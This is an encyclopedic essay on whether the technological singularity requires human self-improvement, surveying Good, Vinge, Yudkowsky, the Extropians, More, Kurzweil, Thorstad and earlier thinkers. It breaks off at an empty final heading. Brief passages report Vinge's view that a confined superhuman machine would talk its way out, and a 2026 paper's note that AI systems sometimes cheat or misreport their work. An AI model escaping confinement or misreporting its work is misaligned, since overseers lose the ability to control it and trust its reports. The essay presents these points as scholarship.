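# Does the technological singularity require human self-improvement? The debate among transhumanists and singularitarians

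## The singularity and the people who argued about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster or more deeply than people can foresee. In most accounts, people build an artificial intelligence cleverer than themselves, and it takes over the work of invention. Much of the early discussion took place among transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind. They wanted to improve people as well as machines, and some of them asked whether people would have to grow in intellect or character for the singularity to happen, or for it to go well. The dispute has no standard name. It runs through essays, manifestos and mailing lists, where writers often used "singularity" for different events.

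### Good's intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" is older than the theory it now names. In his history of transhumanism, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) quotes a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technological progress. Ulam did not mention minds cleverer than ours in this remark, but wrote that progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

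According to Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would also far surpass people at that. It could therefore design a better machine than its human makers had, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

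The first step is fairly secure if one grants the definition. The later steps are less secure, because each machine might improve on its predecessor by less than the last one did, in which case progress would level off instead of exploding. Good's short statement of the argument does not rule this out.

In Good's argument, people build the first machine and are then left behind. Once they can build it, the rest of the argument does not require them to become any cleverer. Good did add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but this concerns the machine's temperament, not ours. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes the condition, while Bostrom's quotation stops just before it.

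Good began the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to the passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* works, he also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it, and later writers kept the argument.

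### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, tied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. For him superhuman intelligence was the essence of the event, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. In the 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that the means of creating such intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways in which it might come about:

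- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, along with their users, that "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the natural human intellect.

Two of these, the interfaces and the biology, depend on changing human beings. The networks are a mixed case, since Vinge included their "associated users" in the entity that wakes up. Only the awake computers leave human minds as they are. Vinge observed that people who talk of creating superhuman intelligence usually mean an artificial intelligence project. He wanted more attention given to what he called intelligence amplification, which he thought was very likely the easier route.

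A person with a sufficiently good brain interface would bring about the singularity on Vinge's terms, and so would a computer with no person attached. Human growth is therefore one way for the singularity to begin, but the list does not quite support the view that it is necessary.

Vinge was much less comfortable than Good about what would follow. He thought that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine such a machine, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He also did not expect governments to prevent its development, since every advance in automation brings an advantage that competitors will want. He considered physical extinction as one possible outcome. But he also imagined a world of obedient superhuman servants, a universe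 filled with "benevolent gods", and added in brackets that one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

Vinge was not certain of any of this. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against the possibility of machine minds, and he reported on an August 1992 workshop where specialists disagreed about the brain's raw computing power. Most thought hardware would match it in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, and Vinge calculated that if they were right, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, he thought, hardware progress would level off and the singularity might never come.

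### Three schools of thought

By the 2000s, "singularity" referred to several different predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an artificial intelligence researcher who had argued about the subject for years, complained that people were mashing them into "Singularity paste", and he separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. Human self-improvement plays a different role in each school, which explains much of the confusion over whether the singularity requires it.

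The school of *accelerating change* starts from the observation that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, and listed Alvin Toffler with a question mark. The claim does not cover whose intelligence increases, so an advocate who also expects human minds to improve, as Kurzweil does, has to add that expectation separately.

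The *event horizon* school is Vinge's. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology will shortly improve on them, through either brain-computer interfaces or artificial intelligence. The future after that will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that it is also absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could say where it would move could play at its level. If the strong claim is true, human growth has a use here, because people who want to see past the horizon must first become as intelligent as whatever is on the other side. But the claim does not imply that the singularity will happen only after they have done so.

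The *intelligence explosion* school follows Good, and Yudkowsky himself belongs to it. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky illustrated this core claim with people rather than thinking machines. He said that people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their augmented intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The claim is general enough that the loop can run through people just as well as through software.

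The strong claim is that the loop runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement in intelligence leads on average to *k* further improvements of about the same size. One improvement then produces *k* in the next round, *k*² in the round after that, and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the rounds shrink and the series totals ten improvements, or 1/(1 − 0.9). If *k* is 1.1, the rounds grow, and the fiftieth alone contains more than a hundred. Yudkowsky claimed that *k* is greater than 1 and that the process continues to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. He gave no measurement of *k*, and it is uncertain whether *k* stays above 1, as it is for the later steps of Good's argument.

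In the strong claim, Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up to the timescale of transistors, which switch far faster than neurons fire. A loop that depends on a biological brain at every step cannot run that fast. Someone who accepts the strong claim therefore has reason to expect machines to outpace people, while someone who accepts only the core claim can treat human enhancement and machine intelligence as two versions of one process.

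Yudkowsky also argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the rough rule that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to make a prediction for 2099. The forecaster would contradict the event horizon claim by predicting what a superhuman mind will do, and the intelligence explosion claim by assuming that progress keeps its old pace once faster minds direct it. Yudkowsky is a partisan of one of the schools he describes, and Kurzweil might not accept how he is classified, but the classification still helps distinguish writers who agree on little except the word "singularity".

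### Transhumanists, Extropians and singularitarians

Transhumanism predates the debate about the singularity. Bostrom traces what appears to be the first use of the word "transhumanism" to a 1957 book by the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". The outlook does not depend on superhuman machines. Bostrom describes it as promoting education and cultural refinement alongside the direct use of medicine and technology on the body. He notes in his history that transhumanists disagree about the singularity, with some thinking it likely and others expecting no very sudden change from artificial intelligence.

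The movement in its modern form dates from 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in California. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Their followers called themselves Extropians and counted self-transformation among their principles. More had changed his name from O'Connor as a reminder always to improve. The Observer (1995), in a bemused portrait of the group, described its greetings, T-shirts and special handshake. The Institute's most lasting product was probably its mailing list, where many of the people in this debate first argued with one another. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more academic.

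Extropians described the singularity quite differently from Good. In a glossary for the Institute, More (2001) credited the term to Vinge and defined it as the period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously" because of nanotechnology, neuroscience, artificial intelligence and perhaps the transfer of minds to computers. In More's definition, "our" development speeds up and artificial intelligence is one of several causes, whereas in Good's account a machine accelerates and people fall behind.

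More remarked in the same message that he had not yet got round to adding "singularitarian". Mark Plus, another Extropian, had introduced the word ten years earlier, in 1991, to mean a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky took it over at the end of the 1990s. A message to the Extropians' list headed "LIST: Singularitarians" invited subscribers to a separate, more selective forum and warned them not to feel insulted if they were turned down.

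In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". The older definition he quoted required only advocating the *idea* that technological progress will cause a singularity. He also attached rough percentages to the degrees of commitment: 25% for helping when a chance happens to turn up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. The name remained in dispute for a while. In September 2000 some members wanted a vote on "Singularians" instead, and when someone on the Extropians' list jokingly proposed "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky answered that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other singularitarian.

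By that time the activists had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000; a note in *The Plan to Singularity* puts its creation in July. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The old name had become something of a burden. Yudkowsky explains on his website that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began, and that the kind he works on has little to do with Moore's law. He also declares everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, so the *Principles* are poor evidence of his later views, though they are good evidence of what singularitarians were being asked to do in 2000.

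Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*, in which he expected the singularity around 2045. He defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Such a person need not work for an institute or try to hasten the singularity. Kurzweil therefore asked for a mild inward change, whereas Plus had asked for belief and Yudkowsky for action.

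None of these definitions settles how much people have to change. Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early answer from outside the movement. He warned that a machine may finish its task long before its makers understand how it did so, so that their criticism comes too late to matter. To avoid disaster, he wrote, our understanding of machines should in general develop at the same pace as their performance. Wiener was asking for better understanding of particular machines, and did not say that people must become more intelligent in general, or morally better. The transhumanists and singularitarians took up the larger question of whether people must become cleverer or better if machines are about to become much cleverer.

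## What it would mean for the singularity to require human growth

The human-growth requirement is the claim that human intellect or morality must improve in parallel with machines. Writers who make this claim do not all mean the same thing by "must", which can express different kinds of necessity. A triangle must have three sides by definition, a fire must have oxygen to burn, and a builder must wear a hard hat for safety, though builders sometimes go without one and survive.

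### Four versions of the requirement

The requirement has four versions:

- definitional: nothing counts as a singularity unless people themselves change;
- causal: machines will not surpass human intelligence unless people first become more capable;
- safety: people will survive the singularity only if their wisdom keeps pace with it;
- value: the singularity will be good for people only if they grow.

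The versions differ on when people have to grow. The causal version requires growth before the machines arrive, the safety version requires it before they become dangerous, and the value version allows it afterwards, perhaps with the machines' help. Someone who wants to build the machines first and improve people later can therefore accept the value version and reject the others.

Imaginary cases help distinguish the versions. Suppose that ordinary programmers, no cleverer or kinder than today's, build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human being. If this can happen, the causal version is false. The definitional version could still be true, but its defender would have to use words oddly and say that a machine transformed the world without a singularity taking place, because the people stayed the same. More's definition, on which "our" evolution speeds up, comes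 close to this, while for Good and Vinge the case is a clear example of what they predicted. The safety version implies that everyone is now in mortal danger, but the case as described doesn't settle whether they are.

Suppose that people copy their minds into computers (uploading), and that the copies improve themselves until they far exceed anyone alive. This singularity satisfies the definitional version, because people have changed. It does not support the causal version, because a route through human minds does not rule out other routes, and because unimproved engineers had to build the scanners. The uploads are also not necessarily safe, since intellect can grow without character. A quarrelsome person, for example, would still be quarrelsome if they thought a thousand times faster.

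In another case, a benevolent machine looks after people who have not changed. It feeds them, cures their diseases and prevents their wars. If such a machine is possible, people can survive without becoming wiser, and the safety version is false. A defender might reply that only very wise designers could have built it, but then only a few engineers would need to be wise, not humanity as a whole. The case does not refute the value version. Whether these people are missing anything important depends on whether a good life consists in safety and comfort or in growing understanding, and no discovery about machines would settle that.

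Finally, a wise society without any enhancement might consider building a superintelligence and decide not to. This case refutes none of the versions, since each concerns what a singularity would require and none occurs here. But it distinguishes wisdom from enhancement, since these people are wise without being enhanced. It also suggests that wisdom can keep pace with machines if people slow the machines down.

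The definitional version mostly depends on how one chooses to use the word "singularity", and the causal version is hard to defend if ordinary programmers can bring about a singularity. Most of the serious disagreement is about safety and value.

### The safety version as an argument

The safety version rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Technological power will grow very fast.
2. The ability to use that power well does not grow with it automatically.
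3. Power without that ability brings disaster.
4. The ability must lie in human minds, and not only in machines or institutions.
5. People can improve human minds in time.

So, to avoid disaster, people must improve in parallel with their machines.

The first three premises show only that the ability has to come from somewhere. Premise 4 places it in humans. Without premise 5, the reasonable conclusion might be to stop building machines, or to despair. Premises 1 and 5 are also in tension, because the faster technology grows, the less time there is to improve people. Stressing the urgency of the danger therefore makes the remedy seem less likely to work.

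The parties to the debate reject different premises. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) denies that power will grow as fast as premise 1 suggests. Kurzweil denies premise 2 because he expects people to merge with their machines and so grow as the machines do. The Singularity Institute denied premise 4 because it hoped to build the necessary wisdom into the machine. Defenders of institutions also deny premise 4, because they would rely on laws and governments. Those who favor slowing technology doubt premise 5 and want to extend the time available.

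Premise 2 has some recent support. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that capabilities could outrun society's capacity to steer and adapt. They note that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. They also expect that people who take less part in AI research could lose the expertise needed to find and fix its problems. If so, the relevant human ability might shrink while the power grows, which is worse than premise 2 supposes.

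Chan and colleagues also give reasons to soften premise 3. Machines might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they become superhuman in general, giving society time to respond. Some new capabilities may also help defenders more than attackers. The remedies they propose are mainly political: governments should find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Someone can therefore share the worry behind the safety version and still look for remedies other than improving human minds.

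### Whether power will grow that fast

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come near the human level. He disputes the further claim that their intelligence will then accelerate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. Even exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. In the model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

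Fast growth can stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the singularity have to show both that fast growth will begin and that it will last.

He gives five reasons to doubt that it will last. The first is that a claim this unusual is improbable at the outset, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough to support it.

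Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding labour and capital while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this problem, because the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain rather than in the researchers.

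The third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building factories and generating electricity might be among the steps they cannot speed up. The fourth reason is physical. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars.

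Lastly, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

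Thorstad then considers two philosophers who defend the hypothesis. David Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

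Bostrom calculates the rate at which intelligence changes by dividing the effort put into improving a system ("optimization power") by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, the rate is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic. How fast intelligence grows therefore depends on whether improvement gets easier as machines get better. To argue that it does, Bostrom cites the regular doublings of Moore's law and assumes that the effort behind them stayed roughly constant. The eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows that it did not, so Thorstad's criticism seems right here.

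Thorstad's argument about ideas is less conclusive. He says it concerns how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research machines could supply. If each improvement adds enough machine researchers, progress can speed up even though every new idea takes more research than the last.

A simple model shows what someone would have to measure. In the model, *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is the amount of research, and *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β. Here λ measures how far extra research helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a model of this kind and uses the ratio *r* = λ/β, the "returns to research". Growth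 accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The ratio plays much the same role as the *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, with the advantage that economists have tried to estimate it.

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They admit that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial. Still, the estimates account for ideas getting harder to find, so Thorstad's second reason is not enough by itself to rule out an intelligence explosion.

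The bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a research economy in which some tasks can still be done only by people. In this model, long-run research capacity can grow no faster than effective computing power grows or the constraint from human-only tasks eases, whichever is slower. Chan and colleagues add that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that an explosion driven by software alone may be impossible if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow. They do not know whether this is the case.

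The capability record of 2025 and 2026 offers mostly indirect evidence on whether the singularity requires human growth. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that the systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and several of the paper's 22 authors work for AI companies. Chan and colleagues also say that the systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The record makes it hard to maintain that machines contribute little to their own improvement, but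 it does not show that these improvements produce further ones.

It also partly answers Thorstad's request for a measure of performance that grows exponentially. In 2023 the best systems could complete research tasks that take human experts seconds, and today's best systems can complete some that take hours or days. Going from thirty seconds to eight hours would be a nearly thousandfold increase. Thorstad could reply that task length is not the same as intelligence, and that companies achieved the increase by using enormous amounts of computing power.

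*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) supports the sceptics with figures showing that annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because scores cannot exceed 100 and gains must shrink as models approach full marks. People also still do most of the research, so rising costs now are little guide to what happens once machines do it.

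Premise 1 does not depend on hyperbolic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the exact condition for a curve to reach infinity at a finite date when machines improve in generations: the lengths of the generations must add up to a finite time, while the improvements add up without limit. Even a quantity that grows by towers of exponents never reaches infinity if the generations do not shorten quickly enough. But if the *n*th generation lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to the level, the curve does reach infinity. A machine that improved a thousandfold in ten years and then stopped would have no singularity in the mathematical sense, and people would have had ten years to become wise enough to live with it.

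Thorstad's objections therefore count more against the intelligence explosion than against the safety version. If he is right, people have longer to prepare, as he notes, and later generations will know more about the machines they face. This weakens premise 1 but helps premise 5. It doesn't settle whether wisdom grows at all, a question that an older literature addresses.

### Russell, Bergson and Huxley

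Premises 2 to 4 do not depend on thinking machines, and writers argued over them when the threatening technologies were aeroplanes and poison gas. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, a hopeful essay on what science would do for mankind. Bertrand Russell replied with *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924), named after the son Daedalus taught to fly, who flew too high.

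Russell's case is close to premises 2 and 3. He argued that science helps people satisfy their desires without improving those desires. Dogs overeat when they can because they inherited the fierce hunger that wolves need when food is scarce. Humans likewise inherited instincts of power and rivalry that suited weaker creatures, and Russell worried more about over-fighting than over-eating. "Science is no substitute for virtue", he wrote. Intelligence would be almost enough if people pursued their own ends rationally, but passion distorts their view even of their own interests. Russell's argument therefore implies that people would have to become kinder, and that making them cleverer would not help much.

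Russell did not doubt that physiology could in time make people kind. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would first have to inject themselves, since otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making recruits more ferocious. "Only kindliness can save the world", Russell concluded, and people who knew how to produce kindliness would not do so unless they were already kind. He expected governments to use the same methods to make people obedient. His argument counts against premise 5 even if the treatment is ready in time, because the people in charge of it need it themselves.

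Russell therefore put his hope in a world government. He thought it would probably be imposed by force and be cruel at first, but might gradually grow milder once it had no rivals to fear. He accepted that power without kindness was leading to disaster, but looked for the remedy in an institution rather than in human minds. He was not very confident of it, and his last sentence suggests that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

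The French philosopher Henri Bergson came closer to the full argument in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932). He regarded tools as artificial organs, and thought engines running on coal and oil had enormously enlarged the human body. The soul had not grown with it, and was now too small to fill this body and too weak to guide it. Bergson blamed this gap for the social and international troubles of his time, and said that the larger body called for "a bigger soul". By this he meant moral energy like that of the great mystics, whose love extends to all mankind and inspires others to follow them.

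Unlike Russell, Bergson thought that moral growth also depends on machinery. He argued that people who fear hunger have little attention for anything higher, so industry would have to feed everyone before mysticism could spread. He complained that it had instead produced luxuries for a few. He saw the improvement of people and the improvement of machines as parts of one process that were no longer advancing together. He advised against waiting for a great mystic to arrive. Without a spiritual reform, he expected regulations to grow more numerous and irritating, and he regarded them as a stopgap. A defender of institutions would say that regulations can be more than that, and Bergson gave no real argument to the contrary.

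Julian Huxley worried less about disaster than about waste. He believed that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacities. His 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, reprinted in *Ethics in Progress* in 2015, compares mankind to someone suddenly made "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without warning or preparation. People cannot refuse the post, because whatever they do now affects the course of evolution on earth. Huxley thought they should prepare for it by exploring human nature, which he considered far less well mapped than the globe.

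Huxley's methods were mild by later standards. He recommended education, more pleasant towns, a policy to limit population growth, and techniques of spiritual development that ordinary people could learn as they learn tennis. The essay mentions no superhuman machines. But Huxley regarded growth as good in itself, which is the central claim of the value version. He described a well-developed, well-integrated personality as the highest product of evolution, and understanding and enjoyment as ends in themselves. By that standard, the unchanged people cared for by the benevolent machine would be safe but would have missed the purpose of their lives.

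## The Extropians and the duty of self-improvement

Huxley looked to education and public policy, but the Extropians asked individuals to begin improving their own minds, characters and bodies at once, using the methods they already had and adding stronger technological ones as these became available. Max More set out this demand in a short manifesto, which he revised for more than a decade. Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association, presents the manifesto in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* as the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism.

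### Self-transformation in More's principles

The demand stands under the heading "Self-Transformation" in four versions from 1992 to 2003. The Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, carries the opening of version 2.01 on its website. Version 2.6 is *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), version 3.0 is More's revision of 1998, and version 3.11 has a new title, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003). More's summary of the principle changed only in its details:

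| Version | Kinds of improvement | Means | Additions to body and mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (1992) | moral, intellectual, physical | reason and critical thinking, responsibility, experiment | biological and neurological augmentation |
| 2.6 (1996) | moral, intellectual, physical | reason and critical thinking, responsibility, experiment | biological and neurological augmentation |
| 3.0 (1998) | moral, intellectual, physical | critical and creative thinking, responsibility, experiment | the same, with emotional and psychological refinement |
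| 3.11 (2003) | ethical, intellectual, physical | critical and creative thinking, perpetual learning, responsibility, proactivity, experiment | physiological and neurological augmentation, with emotional and psychological refinement |

More always included moral or ethical improvement alongside the other two kinds. He saw technology as one means among several, so a person without access to implants or special drugs could still begin improving.

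The specific methods he recommended changed more. In 1996 they included brain-enhancing drugs, computer networks, meditation, fuzzy logic and General Semantics, a system for thinking more clearly by paying attention to language. He expected links between brains and computers to join them soon. In 1998 he replaced fuzzy logic and General Semantics with critical and creative thinking skills, and by 2003 he had also dropped meditation.

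"Duty" is a fair word for what More had in mind, because he thought people should never stop improving themselves. From 1996 onwards he wrote that self-esteem "cannot mean self-satisfaction", since people can always imagine a better self. But he did not impose this duty on anyone. In 1998 he said Extropians concentrate on changing themselves, and try to improve the world only by setting an example and communicating ideas. In 2003 he told readers they were free to reject any of the principles.

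In August 1996 members of the Extropians' mailing list discussed whether self-transformation needed its own heading. Tom Morrow had proposed broader headings with matching mnemonics, one of which spelled "SO LIBIDO". In a message headed *The Extropian Principles*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) replied that "limitless improvement" already implied self-transformation. He saw advantages in dropping the narrower term from the mnemonic but would have hated to lose the idea. More agreed and said that self-transformation would become one of the main parts of the broader principle, but he never made this change. When he announced the next draft in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he wanted a more sober style and had expanded the principles from five to seven. Self-transformation kept its own heading. The 1996 exchange was about how to arrange the principles, and neither man doubted that people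 ought to improve themselves.

One passage in the 1996 version comes close to making self-improvement a requirement. More wrote that people become transhuman only when they have absorbed the Extropian values and "consciously transformed" themselves to be "ready for the future". Once technology allows people to rebuild their bodies and brains, he wrote, those who have changed in this way will be ready to become posthumans, with unprecedented physical, intellectual and psychological abilities. More gave no reason why a brain implant should work only for people with the right values. He may have meant that such people would use it better, which is more plausible. Either way, the passage concerns how people become posthuman, and a machine might still become superintelligent even if no one changed.

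More left this passage out in 1998. He also removed a sentence saying that progress was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a singularity. Even in 1996, then, the duty to improve oneself did not depend on expecting a singularity.

Like Russell, More thought that evolution had left people with urges to fight and dominate. In 1998 he wrote that Extropians try to rise above these urges through self-awareness and respect for others, and in 2003 that people *can* rise above them. He became more cautious about whether longer lives would make people wiser. In 1996 he wrote that they "will foster" wisdom and foresight, but from 1998 only that they "may". Russell would probably have objected that the people who most want to dominate are the least likely to work on themselves. More could not propose forcing them to, because he rejected coercion. For protection against them, he relied on political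 institutions as well as on better people, favouring decentralised power and, from 1998, the rule of law.

### A surge instead of a sudden break

In a written exchange, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), Kurzweil asked More what had led him to the subject. More answered that before he took any interest in accelerating technology, he had seen how limited people are in their wisdom, their intellectual and emotional development, and their senses and bodies. In his early teens he had looked into psychic phenomena. As he learned more science he gave these up, along with religion, and concluded that people would get past their limits only through "science and technology steered by human values". He thus became interested in technology as one means of improving people.

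He then distinguished three meanings of "singularity". One is a prediction horizon, much like Vinge's event horizon. Some people give it a fixed date, while others think it moves further out as people advance. Another, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, is an AI singularity, which resembles Good's intelligence explosion. In happier versions, the machines raise people to their level by uploading them.

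More himself expected a surge, in which technology would transform the human condition quickly but without a sudden break. He thought people would become posthuman in stages, some earlier than others, and would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

He expected this for several reasons. He thought computers would probably match the brain's raw power by about 2030, but he was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow at once. He also complained that forecasters ignore economics, politics, culture and psychology. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. Although More admitted that a single runaway machine was entirely possible, he thought superintelligence was more likely to come from networks of people and computers or from intimate interfaces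 between them, which are two of Vinge's four routes. He placed the posthuman singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

Kurzweil replied that his own calculations implied at least a surge in the first half of the century. In his simplest model, computing power *V* is proportional to *W*, the knowledge of how to build computers, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. If *V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, then d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so both quantities grow exponentially but never become infinite. The model therefore has no point beyond which nobody can foresee the future. Kurzweil added that the growth rate was itself rising. According to his data, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was now doubling every year. He also expected people to enhance themselves by merging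 with their technology, so that someone would always be able to understand the latest changes.

More and Kurzweil agreed less than this suggests. Kurzweil said that exponential growth becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no knee. It multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, and the apparent bend moves with the graph's scale. More was describing a historical episode that might end. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as finding the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'". He thought a surge might slow down or trail off, and that there might be a series of them, but Kurzweil's equations don't allow for either possibility.

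More returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. In a sentence from the August essay that a reader quoted in the comments, More said it was important to discuss whether to expect an intelligence explosion once machines reach or exceed human intelligence. He also asked whether people could keep change accelerating while avoiding both the explosion and the prediction horizon. He now treated the runaway machine as something people might be able to avoid, whereas in 2002 he had mainly treated it as the less likely outcome.

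The reader answered that transhumanism would achieve this and was therefore "a moral mandate". That is doubtful, because enhancing some people does not stop others from building a machine that improves itself. Another reader denied that change was accelerating, and gave figures showing that American productivity rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. If the figures are right, they are evidence against smooth acceleration, though they are compatible with bursts of growth that later slow. They also end before the recent advances in AI.

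Of the four versions of the human-growth requirement, More most clearly supports the value version. He thought human limits were bad in themselves and that the technology's purpose was to overcome them. His surge, which consists largely of changes in people, resembles the definitional version, but he offered it as one of three meanings of "singularity" and accepted that others use the word differently.

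He gave the causal version only partial support. The surge would take "hard work, intelligence, determination, and some wisdom and luck", but people might already have enough of these. He also allowed that a runaway machine could arrive first, so human growth cannot be strictly necessary. He said less about safety. He feared that people might destroy the human race with biological weapons, and he wanted human values to steer technology, but he did not argue that wisdom must grow as fast as power.

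### Whether belief in the singularity makes people passive

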